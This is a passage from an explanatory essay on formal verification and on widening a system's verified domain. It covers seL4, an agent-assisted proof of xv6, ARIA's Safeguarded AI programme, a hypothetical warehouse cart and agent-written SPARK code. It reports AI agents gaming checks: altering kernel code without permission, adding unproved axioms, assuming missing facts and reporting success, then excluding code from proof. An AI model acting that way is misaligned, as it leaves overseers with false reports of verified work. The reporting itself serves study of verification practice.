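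The layers made some additions easier to prove. For example, the team proved that programs cannot exceed their access rights, and that the kernel can be set up so that no information passes between programs it is meant to separate. They proved both properties for abstract versions of the specification, and the existing proof extended the results to the C code. Klein and colleagues report that this took significantly less effort than the original proof.

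A new processor is a harder change because it affects the lower layers and sometimes the top one. seL4 lets programs manage page tables, which tell the processor where each program's memory is located in physical memory. The ARM version had two levels of these tables, and both are among the objects that programs can use. A processor with a different page-table format can therefore change the specification as well as the code.

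In 2014 the proof covered seL4 on two generations of 32-bit ARM processors, ARMv6 and ARMv7. seL4 also ran on Intel's x86 processors, but nobody had verified that version. A user who moved to it from a verified ARM version would have kept nearly all of the kernel's features but lost the proof's guarantee. A formal argument carried large parts of the proof over to an experimental x86 version that used several processor cores at once.

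### A timing guarantee that lapsed

The proof that seL4 behaves correctly does not cover how long an operation takes, and many controllers also need a time limit. The braking rule for cars, for example, assumes a decision at least every T seconds, and a kernel that delays the controller for longer breaks that assumption.

In 2011 researchers calculated a worst-case execution time for seL4 on ARMv7, which is an upper limit on the time between the processor entering the kernel and leaving it. An analysis tool examines every path through the binary, adds up the longest time each instruction could take, and finds the slowest path. This requires limits on how many cycles each instruction can take and how many times each loop can repeat. Later work proved the loop limits from the source code and excluded paths that could never occur.

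*Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, by Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, explains how this guarantee lapsed. The developers of Chronos, the analysis tool, stopped maintaining it. Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, though it later resumed for its simpler processors. Meanwhile, seL4 moved to 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors and gained a version that gives each program a budget of processor time. The correctness proof was repeated for the 64-bit processors, and the proof for the new version on RISC-V was complete by June 2026. The timing analysis was not updated to match, and seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees". Nobody had found a mistake in the old analysis, but it covered a kernel version and a processor that users had stopped using.

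Restoring it meant adapting another tool, Heptane, which could analyse ordinary RISC-V programs but not a kernel. Heptane did not support some of the instructions that only kernels use. It could handle only functions that return to their caller, whereas a kernel exits through a special instruction that hands control back to a program. It could also follow only simple uses of memory addresses, and some of its algorithms were too slow for code of this size. Sillitoe and colleagues changed 102 files. A recent graduate with no experience of timing analysis or formal methods did most of the work, spending five to six months on it full-time. The tool now analyses all 11,000 lines of the kernel in about three hours.

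The analysis gives a worst case of 21 million cycles, but this is still not a guarantee, because it assumes that every loop runs ten times and that every instruction that doesn't use memory takes three cycles. Sillitoe and colleagues chose these values as placeholders and call the result an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. A few loops have no fixed limit because their length depends on how the user has configured the system. The team also had to switch off two compiler features to make the binary easier to analyse, so a future guarantee would apply to kernels built the same way.

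They plan to find the true instruction times for a processor called CVA6, whose design is public. They run each of its calculating units in simulation with random inputs and note the longest delay. Random inputs can miss the worst case, so they then use a model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviours of a design, to try to prove that the unit never takes longer. If it finds a counterexample, they raise the limit or correct their description of the unit's inputs. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027. With a closed design, they would have to trust the manufacturer's figures, which for some years weren't available.

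### xv6 and a model of the whole computer

xv6 is a small Unix-like system that students at MIT modify in their coursework. It has about 6,600 lines of C and assembly code, and its developers did not design it for verification. It does several things that make proofs hard. It runs on several processor cores at once, accepts interrupts while the kernel is working, and lets the disk write directly to memory. seL4 avoids much of this, since its verified version uses one core, checks for interrupts only at a few points and leaves direct memory access by devices out of the proof.

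Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6 with Claude Code. They proved their theorems about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they didn't have to trust the compiler. Their environment model starts from the official formal description of RISC-V processors, which is written in the Sail language and specifies each step inside an instruction. They added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the other devices and power failures. They call the framework MachCSL.

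By one of the theorems, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in response. This holds for every order in which the cores and devices might act, and after any number of power cuts. If the user runs an unverified program instead, the theorem does not restrict the output, but the program still cannot corrupt the kernel.

There are too many possible orders of events to examine each one separately. The proof instead uses concurrent separation logic, in which code may access a memory location only if it owns that location. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. xv6 prevents this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. In the proof, a core gains ownership of the counter when it takes the lock and gives up ownership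 when it releases the lock. The proof of the addition then doesn't have to account for other cores, as long as every other function also follows the ownership rules.

These rules make each function's specification a contract. Kaashoek and Zeldovich keep each kernel function's specification, instructions, proof and links to other functions in separate files. A proof assumes only the specifications of the functions it calls.

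The project took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 330,000 of these, and agents wrote the rest. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the two researchers' time. About 265,000 of the agent-written lines, including the rules for reasoning about individual instructions, are not specific to xv6, so a proof of another kernel on the same model could start from them.

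The xv6 proof has about 190 agent-written lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with 48 for seL4. The ratios are not directly comparable, because the xv6 proof covers several cores, a file system and user programs, and describes the machine in more detail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also wanted proofs that Rocq could check quickly, so they asked agents to spell out steps that a human would leave to automation. They later had an agent translate the whole proof to Lean, which took far less supervision than the original. The Lean version was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check.

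### Updating the proof for a new kernel

A proof about exact bytes breaks easily. One extra line of C can move other functions to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an old address fails, even if the function it covers works as before. Kaashoek and Zeldovich think human proof engineers would be unlikely to repair all these proofs after each change.

They updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Their records show how long 25 of these updates took, from the request to the finished proof. The table also includes the three times they switched to a new version of the processor model.

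| Change | Agent time |
|---|---|
| New xv6 version, fastest | 2 minutes |
| New xv6 version, median | 35 minutes |
| New xv6 version, slowest | 12.2 hours |
| Processor model: correction to page-table writes, with other updates | 10.9 hours |
| Processor model: different treatment of axioms | 1.7 hours |
| Processor model: separate labels for reading instructions and data | 0.8 hours |

The median update changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof and took two prompts. All 25 updates together took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' total working time. The share was this low partly because the agents also made the next update easier by replacing fixed addresses with names wherever they could and writing scripts to correct the remaining addresses throughout the proof.

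In the slowest update, the developers had added a check to the C code, so a specification changed as well as the addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing specifications is the slowest part of the process. Strengthening the specification of one system call can affect many files. If nobody knows what the specification should be, the agent has to keep revising it after failed attempts. When they worked on the "echo" theorem, each round took about an hour.

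The median therefore measures the effort of maintaining a proof while the domain stays much the same, which is similar to repairing a proof after code has moved to a helper function. It is of little use for estimating the effort of widening the domain, which usually changes what the specifications assume.

### A correction to the processor model

The change to the processor model that took the most work began when Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not complete a proof about page tables, which led them to an error in the official RISC-V model. When a program uses a page of memory, the processor marks the page's entry in the page table as "accessed" and, if the program writes to the page, as "dirty". In the model, the processor wrote the marked entry back without checking whether it was still valid, so one core could delete an entry to free the page and another core could then accidentally restore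 it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sent a correction to the model's developers, who agreed that this was an error.

The correction removed a harmful behaviour from the model and added no new conditions for the kernel to handle. Such a change needed no new proof in the braking model, but here it took 10.9 hours of agent time, partly because the new version of the processor model included other changes. The proofs also follow the model step by step, so the page-table proofs had to match the new steps.

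### Testing the model against real machines

A proof on this model applies to a real computer only if the model allows every behaviour the computer can show. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested this on three reference machines: the whole-computer RISC-V emulator QEMU, a circuit board with a JH7110 chip, and a simulation of the CVA6 processor.

Each test is a short assembly program that writes its results to a page of memory. The researchers run it on a reference machine, record the page, and then prove in Rocq that the model can produce the same page. When several cores race to use the same memory, a test can have several results, so the researchers try to collect as many as possible. For each result, the proof must give an order of events in the model that leads to it.

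A test counts as passed if it does something the model leaves undefined, such as sending the disk a type of request that xv6 never uses. This is sound because the kernel proof shows that xv6 never performs an undefined operation.

The similar tests for landing aircraft tolerated some estimates outside the perception contract. For the kernel, one result that the model cannot produce is enough to reject the model. But the kernel tests don't give a probability that the model is right, because the researchers chose them to probe particular features rather than sampling them at random.

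The 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. The table shows some of them and what the researchers did.

| What the machine did | Machine | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Completed disk requests out of order | QEMU | Widened the model and changed the disk driver's proof |
| Returned old values from shared memory | QEMU | Widened the model and changed many proofs |
| Kept running old instructions after the code in memory had changed | JH7110 board | Widened the model |
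| Applied priority limits to interrupts | QEMU | Corrected the model; xv6 doesn't use them |
| Kept a stored page-table entry that the model had dropped | QEMU | Left the model as it was |
| Let cores other than the first use their own timer registers | JH7110 board | Left the model as it was |

Tests find cases in which a machine does more than the model allows, while the proof can reveal cases in which developers have relied on the behavior of one machine. RISC-V processors can either mark page-table entries themselves or interrupt the kernel so that the kernel can mark them. According to the specification, a processor starts in the second mode, and the kernel must enable the first. QEMU starts in the first mode, for compatibility with older software. The developers of xv6 had tested it only on QEMU and never enabled that mode, so on hardware that follows the specification, xv6 would have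 received interrupts that it couldn't handle. The proof revealed this because the model follows the specification. The reasoning about Ariane's horizontal bias also relied on the behavior of one machine.

### Disk requests in any order

The first disk model carried out requests in the order the kernel sent them, but QEMU's disk sometimes finished a later request first. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the model to allow any order. This made the driver's invariant false, so the agents had to replace the invariant and repair the driver's proofs.

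The change affected only the driver. The file system above it uses a function that reads or writes a disk block, and this function's specification had never guaranteed that writes would finish in order. The file system's proofs already allowed for writes finishing out of order, so they remained valid. If the specification had included the ordering that the first model happened to guarantee, the new behaviour would have affected the file system and perhaps its protection against power cuts.

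### Weaker promises about memory

The first model of shared memory was sequentially consistent, meaning that all cores see every write as soon as it happens. Suppose the memory cells x and y both contain 0. Core 1 writes 1 to x and then reads y, while core 2 writes 1 to y and then reads x. In this model at least one core reads 1, because the read that follows the second write sees both writes. On an x86 processor both cores can read 0, because each core may hold its own write in a private buffer before the other can see it. The researchers ran QEMU on an x86 machine, and their tests detected behaviour that the model could not produce.

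The new model treats memory as a log of all writes. Each core has a timestamp, the position in the log up to which it must take writes into account. When a core reads, it may get any value that was current at or after its timestamp, though it always sees its own writes. In the example, core 1's write is entry 1 of the log and core 2's write is entry 2. Both timestamps are still 0, so each core may miss the other's write, and both can read 0. Fence instructions move a core's timestamp forward when the program needs fresh values.

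The new model allows more behaviours than x86 does. Suppose core 1 writes 5 to a data cell and then sets a flag to 1, and core 2 reads the flag as 1 and then reads the data. An x86 processor guarantees that core 2 reads 5. The new model allows core 2 to read the old value unless there is a fence between its two reads. The model therefore covers processors that reorder reads, and the proof covers more behaviours than QEMU shows on that machine.

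The proofs for much of the kernel could keep their old style of reasoning. In the old proofs, a piece of code could own a memory location with a known value. The new framework keeps this notion but defines it as ownership of the location's whole history of writes, together with a guarantee that the current core's timestamp is late enough for that core to see the latest write. Code that uses locks properly always meets this condition, so its proofs can treat memory as if every core saw every write immediately.

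The proof of the locks themselves had to change. When core 1 releases a lock and core 2 takes it, core 2 must see everything that core 1 wrote while holding the lock. The new proof associates each lock with the point in the log where it was last released. Taking a lock uses an atomic instruction, which moves the core's timestamp to the end of the log, so the core can't miss any earlier write.

Other parts of xv6 read shared memory without taking a lock first. Before a core takes a lock, for example, it checks whether it already holds that lock, and stops the whole system if it does. If cores can read old values, a core might read its own identifier from an earlier time it held the lock and stop the system needlessly. The proof has to show that this can't happen, and that a program that moves from one core to another still sees its own writes.

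The specification of the function that frees a page of memory turned out to be too demanding. It required the caller to own the page and to see a stable value in every cell. The allocator does not use those values, and under the new model a caller might not be able to show that they were stable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich weakened the requirement to ownership alone, and the new contract refines the old one.

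### What the memory change cost

The hardest proofs to adapt were those for two caches, one for disk blocks and one for inodes (the records that describe files). An agent spent about two days revising its design for the new memory model, and each revision revealed further problems. Asking the agent to step back and rethink did not help.

The researchers then gave all of its design documents to a second agent, which found several deep flaws, and a third agent found more. The three agents passed a new design back and forth about ten times within a few hours. They also wrote the definitions and specifications in Rocq, leaving the proofs for later, to check that the plan at least fitted together. The first agent then finished the proofs for the disk-block cache in about two hours. The inode cache needed more rounds of review.

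Kaashoek and Zeldovich give no total for the effort the memory change took. Their change log shows that the second version of the paper, dated 20 September 2026, was the first to allow reordered reads and model the instruction cache. That version also added the theorem about "echo" and the proofs of several user programs, so the dates don't show how much effort the memory model took on its own. The work on the two caches alone suggests that it took well over the effort of a typical kernel update. Most of the time recorded for the disk-block cache was spent finding a workable design.

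### Old instructions in the cache

A processor keeps recently used instructions in an instruction cache. RISC-V doesn't require this cache to reflect changes to the instructions in memory, and on the JH7110 board it kept the old instructions until the program executed a special fence. The problem never appeared on QEMU. The new model gives each core a second timestamp for instructions, which only that fence moves forward.

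The kernel's own code never changes while it runs, so the proofs can treat it as permanent. But when xv6 starts a program, it may load the code into memory that an earlier program used, and the processor could then run the earlier program's leftover instructions. xv6 had no fence at this point, so its guarantee was false on machines that behave like the board. No proof could have covered those machines without a change to the kernel, so the researchers added the fence just before the kernel hands control to a program.

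Updating the processor model to distinguish instructions from data took the 0.8 hours in the table. That time does not include describing the cache or proving that the fence is sufficient.

### What the people did

The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many told an agent to specify and prove the next function. In the longer ones, the researchers settled design questions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents wrote proofs well once they had a clear specification, but were poor at inventing abstractions and at deciding which part of the kernel should own which piece of memory. For the file system, the agents at first described everything in terms of the bytes on the disk. The specifications became so long that the work stalled until the researchers insisted on abstract notions of a file and a directory.

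Three parts of the proof needed three attempts each: the kernel's page tables, the safety of running arbitrary user programs, and the file system's recovery after a power cut. In each case, the researchers threw away the agent's work and started again with a more precise goal. They say they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves beforehand.

Agents also changed what they were supposed to prove. The file-system function that creates new files could not be proved correct because another function contained a bug. In one attempt, an agent altered the kernel's code to make the proof work, and in another it added an unproved axiom. The researchers caught the altered code because the agent had no permission to change the official xv6 code, and the axiom because an automatic check lists all the axioms that the main theorem uses.

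They found another problem almost by chance. Near the end, they asked an agent to file away the documents of completed projects, and it replied that the work on power cuts was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover recovering the files that users had changed. A design document mentioned this among many other details, but the researchers had not read it in full. Rocq could not have flagged the problem, just as it did not flag CertiGC's outdated premise.

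People therefore still have to read the final theorem, but that is much less work than reading the proof. The theorem about user sessions depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines of the official processor model. Its correctness doesn't depend on anyone reading the intermediate specifications, because Rocq checks that they fit together.

These figures come from two researchers with unusual experience. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both have worked on verified file systems for more than a decade. A team that knew less about the kernel or separation logic might need far more prompts, or might not notice when an agent was making no progress. The records are also missing about 9% of the sessions, because Claude Code deletes old transcripts by default.

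### Machines outside the model

The theorems cover only safety, meaning that the kernel never does anything wrong. They do not guarantee that it does anything at all, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy them. The researchers can see that xv6 responds when they run it. They also have not proved that one program can't learn another's secrets, which the seL4 team did prove for their kernel.

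The researchers have to trust Rocq's proof checker, the official processor model, the tool that translates that model for Rocq and the script that turns the kernel's bytes into Rocq definitions. They must also trust their own models of memory, devices and power failures, which they can check only by testing.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich already know that the official model is too narrow in some places. For example, processors store recently used page-table entries in a small internal table. The model describes one design for this table, with 64 slots and a fixed slot for each entry, and QEMU kept an entry that this design would have dropped. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that the model should allow many designs, but they considered that change beyond the scope of their project.

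The new memory model also allows fewer reorderings of memory operations than the RISC-V standard does, so a RISC-V chip could follow the standard and still do something that the proof doesn't cover. To include such chips, the researchers would have to widen the model again and check whether each fence in xv6 is still strong enough.

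## Could a verified AI system widen its domain step by step?

A wet road changes one number in a braking rule, and a new disk model changes the proof of its driver. But an AI system that acts in the physical world depends on physical laws, sensors, a neural controller and ordinary software, and a single new operating condition can affect all of them. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods, called guaranteed safe AI, for building such systems with proofs.

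### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate is relative to the world model, so it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. To widen the domain, engineers have to extend the world model and obtain a new certificate. For a system whose domain is widened often, this is practical only if each new certificate takes much less work to obtain than the first.

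The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made this a research aim in its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024). The call asked for mathematical languages for world models, specifications, neural systems and proofs, and for "version control" of them, meaning incremental updates or "patches". For example, one patch might add wet floors to a world model, and a matching patch to the proof would contain only the steps that wet floors affect.

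Nora Ammann, director of the resulting programme, describes a database for this work in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI agents would store models, specifications and proofs in it, and it would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Checking would be incremental, so adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking everything. When two agents' changes conflict, the database would identify the constraint that the changes jointly violate.

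This design makes additions easy, but widening a domain often contradicts something already stored. Suppose a warehouse model contains the axiom "every surface is dry", and an engineer adds "the yard is wet". These contradict each other, and an agent could prove anything from a contradiction. It is safer to attach the assumption to each theorem that needs it, as in "on a dry surface, the cart stops within 0.7 m". Every old theorem then stays true, but those about dry surfaces don't apply in the yard. The database could list the theorems that depend on dryness, but someone would still have to find replacements for them, as CertiGC's developers did for their invariant.

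### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has changed its plans considerably since 2024. It originally wanted to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine British teams received funding to work on quantitative safety guarantees. The intended applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

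In late 2025 the programme cancelled a planned £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive "soon by default", and it moved the money to mathematical tools. It then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA), says the nine existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The team on one of them, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

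The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA says it is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* also lists a £20 million call for three to six teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and ARIA will have a separate partner attack each finished system. The current deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027.

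Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. Until then, the programme is more likely to show how efficiently agents can update proofs when software changes than how a verified physical system performs in new surroundings, because the call designed for such systems didn't go ahead.

### What a robotaxi operator relies on

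Driverless taxi companies already widen their domains without such certificates. Before adding a city or a type of weather, an operator collects driving data in those conditions, runs simulations and writes a safety case, an argument that the evidence shows the service is safe enough. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) names two of the standards involved, ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO 21448 for risks from a system's own limitations, for example when it operates outside its specified domain.

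A formal step would need much of the same data as a safety case but would use it to support narrower claims. In a safety case, a million kilometres without a serious crash directly supports the claim that the service is safe on similar roads. In a formal step, the data supports claims such as "the brakes achieve at least 1.5 m/s²", and a proof derives safety from those claims for every combination of speeds, positions and timings in the model. The proof also shows which earlier results still apply.

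### A hypothetical step: from a warehouse into a rainy yard

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a driverless cart carries goods around a warehouse at up to 2 m/s. It has the three parts that Ammann describes for automated control: a main controller (here a neural network), a runtime monitor, and a backup controller (here one that brakes). A proof shows that the cart never hits a stationary obstacle. The owner now wants the cart to cross a yard in the rain.

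In the table, "free" means the old result applies unchanged, and "recomputed" means a program repeats a known calculation with new numbers. "Repaired" means someone has to change a statement or an argument. "New evidence" means someone has to measure something.

| Part | Warehouse | Rainy yard | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the braking rule | Any braking rate above a minimum | The same | Free |
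| Weakest braking, strongest acceleration | 3 and 1 m/s² | 1.5 and 1.5 m/s² | New evidence |
| Largest error in measured distance | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | New evidence |
| Measured distance needed to accelerate at 2 m/s | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | Recomputed |
| Indoor network, away from the door | Checked | Not in use | Free |
| Yard network | – | Needs a check | Recomputed |
| Doorway | Counts as a wall | Has a speed limit | Repaired |
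| Floor just inside the door | Dry | Wet from the wheels | New evidence, repaired |
| Monitor | Indoor conditions | Adds rain, slope and temperature | Repaired, new evidence |
| Fallback | Stop | Stop and wait, or return with a margin | Repaired |

**Physical parameters.** On wet, level concrete the cart brakes at 2 m/s². A 5% downhill slope reduces this to 1.5 m/s² and raises the cart's acceleration from 1 to 1.5 m/s². Engineers could easily miss the change in acceleration, because the old model was built for a flat warehouse floor and has no slope. The proof of the braking rule needs no changes if it covers any braking rate above a minimum. If it assumes a constant rate, it needs repair, because braking varies between the yard's puddles and dry patches.

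**Perception.** The cart estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. Engineers need a new error bound for rain, which they can get by placing obstacles at known distances. To be 99.9% confident that at most one estimate in 10,000 is off by more than 0.5 m, they need about 69,000 independent samples with no errors that large. Repeated pictures of the same puddle aren't independent. The cart makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so even this bound allows three or four such errors an hour. Most would be harmless because the cart is rarely close to its limits, but the proof doesn't cover them.

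**Neural controller.** As with the cruise control on a wet road, the indoor network's check doesn't carry over to the yard. At 2 m/s and a measured 1.5 m from an obstacle, the cart is allowed to accelerate indoors but not in the yard. Engineers could retrain the network with the surface as an extra input, but then they would have to verify it again for the warehouse too. Adding a second network for the yard avoids this because the first stays unchanged. A verifier can check the second network against the same formula with the yard's numbers.

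In the old model the doorway was a wall, so the cart always stopped before it. Suppose engineers remove the wall from the model but keep the indoor rule, and a pallet stands 1 m outside. The rule lets the cart reach the doorway at 2 m/s, because it needs only 0.7 m to stop on dry concrete. If it starts braking there, it slides down the wet slope outside and hits the pallet at 1 m/s. To stop in time, it must cross the doorway at no more than 1.7 m/s.

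To enforce such a limit, the cart must judge distances in a rainy yard while it is still indoors. Images taken inside the warehouse or out in the yard don't cover this view, so the doorway needs its own tests.

On the return journey, the cart's wheels carry water indoors, so it can no longer brake at 3 m/s² near the door, and raindrops on the lens may push the distance error above 0.2 m. The old proof was correct for a dry floor and a clean lens, but the widening has made both assumptions false inside the old domain. A check limited to the yard would miss this. Engineers have to measure how far the water spreads and how long the lens stays wet, and apply the yard's rule indoors until the floor and lens are dry.

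**Monitor.** The cart needs a list of permitted conditions, such as rain below a certain rate, a slope of at most 5% and a temperature well above freezing. Rafie and colleagues' tool, VeriODD, translates such lists into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the current situation satisfies them. In their example, a parking assistant rejects a snow-covered space on the road's shoulder. A snow-covered space elsewhere would pass, because the list excludes slippery surfaces only on the shoulder and in the car's own lane. The solver can't check whether the engineers intended this.

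Engineers could use the same kind of solver to confirm that the new list still permits every old indoor condition. They would also need evidence that the sensors can detect each condition. The cart has no sensor that measures grip before the cart brakes, so the list uses temperature to rule out ice, but this check could miss a frozen drain in the shade.

If the rain gets too heavy, the backup controller can stop the cart, which the braking rule always allows. Driving back to the warehouse is harder because the route lies outside the proved conditions. Engineers could test the cart in rain of up to 10 mm an hour but let it leave the warehouse only below 5 mm, which gives it time to return while the proof still holds. If they later find a mistake in the yard's model, they can close the door and restore the earlier version, in which the doorway is a wall. The old guarantee applies again once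 the floor and lens are dry.

All of this assumes that nothing else in the yard moves. If lorries use the yard, either the cart needs a different braking rule and a new proof, or someone has to keep the lorries out while the cart crosses.

### The case for cheap proofs and confined changes

Proponents can point out that computers would do much of this work. A verifier can check the yard network overnight, and AI agents can repair many of the proofs, as they did for xv6. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically grown quickly with system size, and expects AI to change this most. Certificates suit AI agents because they can be very hard to find but are easy to check, so a small trusted program can check what an untrusted agent found.

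Contracts keep each change local. If the supplier of the cart's sensor provides a model with an error of at most 0.2 m in rain, the distance needed at 2 m/s falls from 2.2 to 1.9 m, and the braking proof stays the same. Burgio and colleagues also propose a runtime monitor to check that each component meets its contract.

HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, also provides some evidence from practice. Professional attackers tested real vehicles with verified components, including seL4 on a manned helicopter. According to Ammann, the verified parts withstood sustained attacks. This supports proofs about software in a known machine, but it doesn't show that a proof about weather or people would hold up as well.

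### The objection about the environment model

Dickson (2024) and other critics of formal verification for AI safety argue that the environment model is the hard part and that nobody can prove it. In the yard, the engineers measured braking on concrete. If they forgot a steel drain cover, which is more slippery than concrete when wet, every proof would still check and the cart could still crash. Each widening adds claims about the world that could be wrong in the same way, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the number of these claims.

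Burgio and colleagues support formal methods but raise two problems. Verifying a large system requires simplifying it, and the simplification may leave out a critical behaviour. Companies also have to weigh the cost of a formal model against the need to keep updating the vehicle, a particular concern for a product that widens its domain every few months.

Supporters have partial answers. ARIA wants its theory teams to over-approximate many application domains, so that models include too much rather than too little. Ammann wants models that can express Knightian uncertainty, where engineers can state a range but not how likely each value is. For the cart, they could assume that braking lies anywhere between 0.5 and 3 m/s². That range would include the drain cover if braking on it exceeds 0.5 m/s². But the cart would then have to allow 4 m to stop from full speed, which may make it too slow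 to be useful.

Wide ranges help only with quantities that appear in the model. They would not reveal that the slope also affects acceleration or that wheels carry water indoors. To find such omissions, Ammann proposes better tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions while they review a specification, and runtime monitors that check whether observations are consistent with the model. As on the half-wet road, though, a monitor might detect the drain cover only when the cart was already on it.

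The critics are right that a proof can't show that its own environment model is accurate. A robotaxi company's safety case has the same gap, since it can also leave out a drain cover. A formal proof at least lists the assumptions on which safety depends. Its particular danger is that people may take "proved safe in the yard" to cover the real yard, when it covers only the modelled one.

### Defects that survived proof

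Missing assumptions can do damage even in software, where the environment is much simpler than a yard. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for formal proof. The software included encryption algorithms, secure network protocols and a messaging client. The verifier, GNATprove, discharged 49,280 proof obligations, yet the software still contained defects.

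One defect is a small version of the widening problem. FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes with different parameters. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. All of the proof obligations passed, and so did the official test values for that size. Only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.

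Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the FrodoKEM proofs showed only that the program had no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their type. No proof obligation stated what the encoder had to compute. A full specification for all sizes could have caught the error, but only if its writer had read the standard correctly. The evidence therefore shows the danger of incomplete specifications more than a weakness of complete ones.

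The other main example concerns a contract between two computers. SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, derives its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The proofs passed and the initial connection worked, but the first encrypted message exchanged with the independent program OpenSSH failed. If both computers had run the agent's code, they would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have succeeded, so agreement between two sides written by one agent doesn't show that either is correct.

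The agents also looked for ways around the checks. When one couldn't complete some proofs, it inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume the missing facts, and reported success. Human review caught the false assumptions. After a new rule prohibited such commands, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof instead. Engineers can't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. An agent extending a proof to a wider domain could likewise assume facts about the new part instead of proving them.

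One module nonetheless took only about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a comparable task. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times but calls this single comparison illustrative only. The proposed remedies are practical. Standards bodies could publish specifications in a formal language, and separate agents could write independent versions from the same standard, so that a misreading by one would show up as a disagreement between versions. Neither works as well for the yard, which has no official standard.

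### Systems without a formal input domain

Engineers can widen the cart's domain step by step because they can describe it with a few quantities, such as braking, slope and distance error. They have no such description to start from for a general-purpose language model. The model accepts any text up to some length, so its formal input set already contains every question it could be asked. When a company begins to offer the model for medical advice, the input set stays the same, but different people read the answers and use them differently, and nobody has a mathematical description of that change.

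A formal specification is missing too. Whether an answer meets the requirement "must not harm the patient" depends on the patient's body, how they understand the answer and what they do next. Splitting the domain into D and Δ doesn't help, because neither D nor the property that should hold on it has a formal definition. Faster verifiers and proofs that take less work would not provide those definitions.

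Engineers can instead verify what the model produces. An unverified language model can write a controller, a program or a delivery plan, and a small checker can test its certificate. The product has its own domain, which can grow as the cart's did. Ammann bases the programme on this idea, so that AI agents can do most of the work without anyone having to trust them blindly. According to the thesis, the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. It leaves open whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If the agents also help write the world model and the specification, people have to check both closely.

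Another approach is to verify the boundary around an agent, as with xv6, whose proof shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel. Engineers could then add permissions one at a time, for example by letting an agent that may read one folder also send email to a single address. That permission can be described exactly in formal terms, and engineers could prove that no message reaches any other address. The proof would not cover the effect of the messages on their reader.
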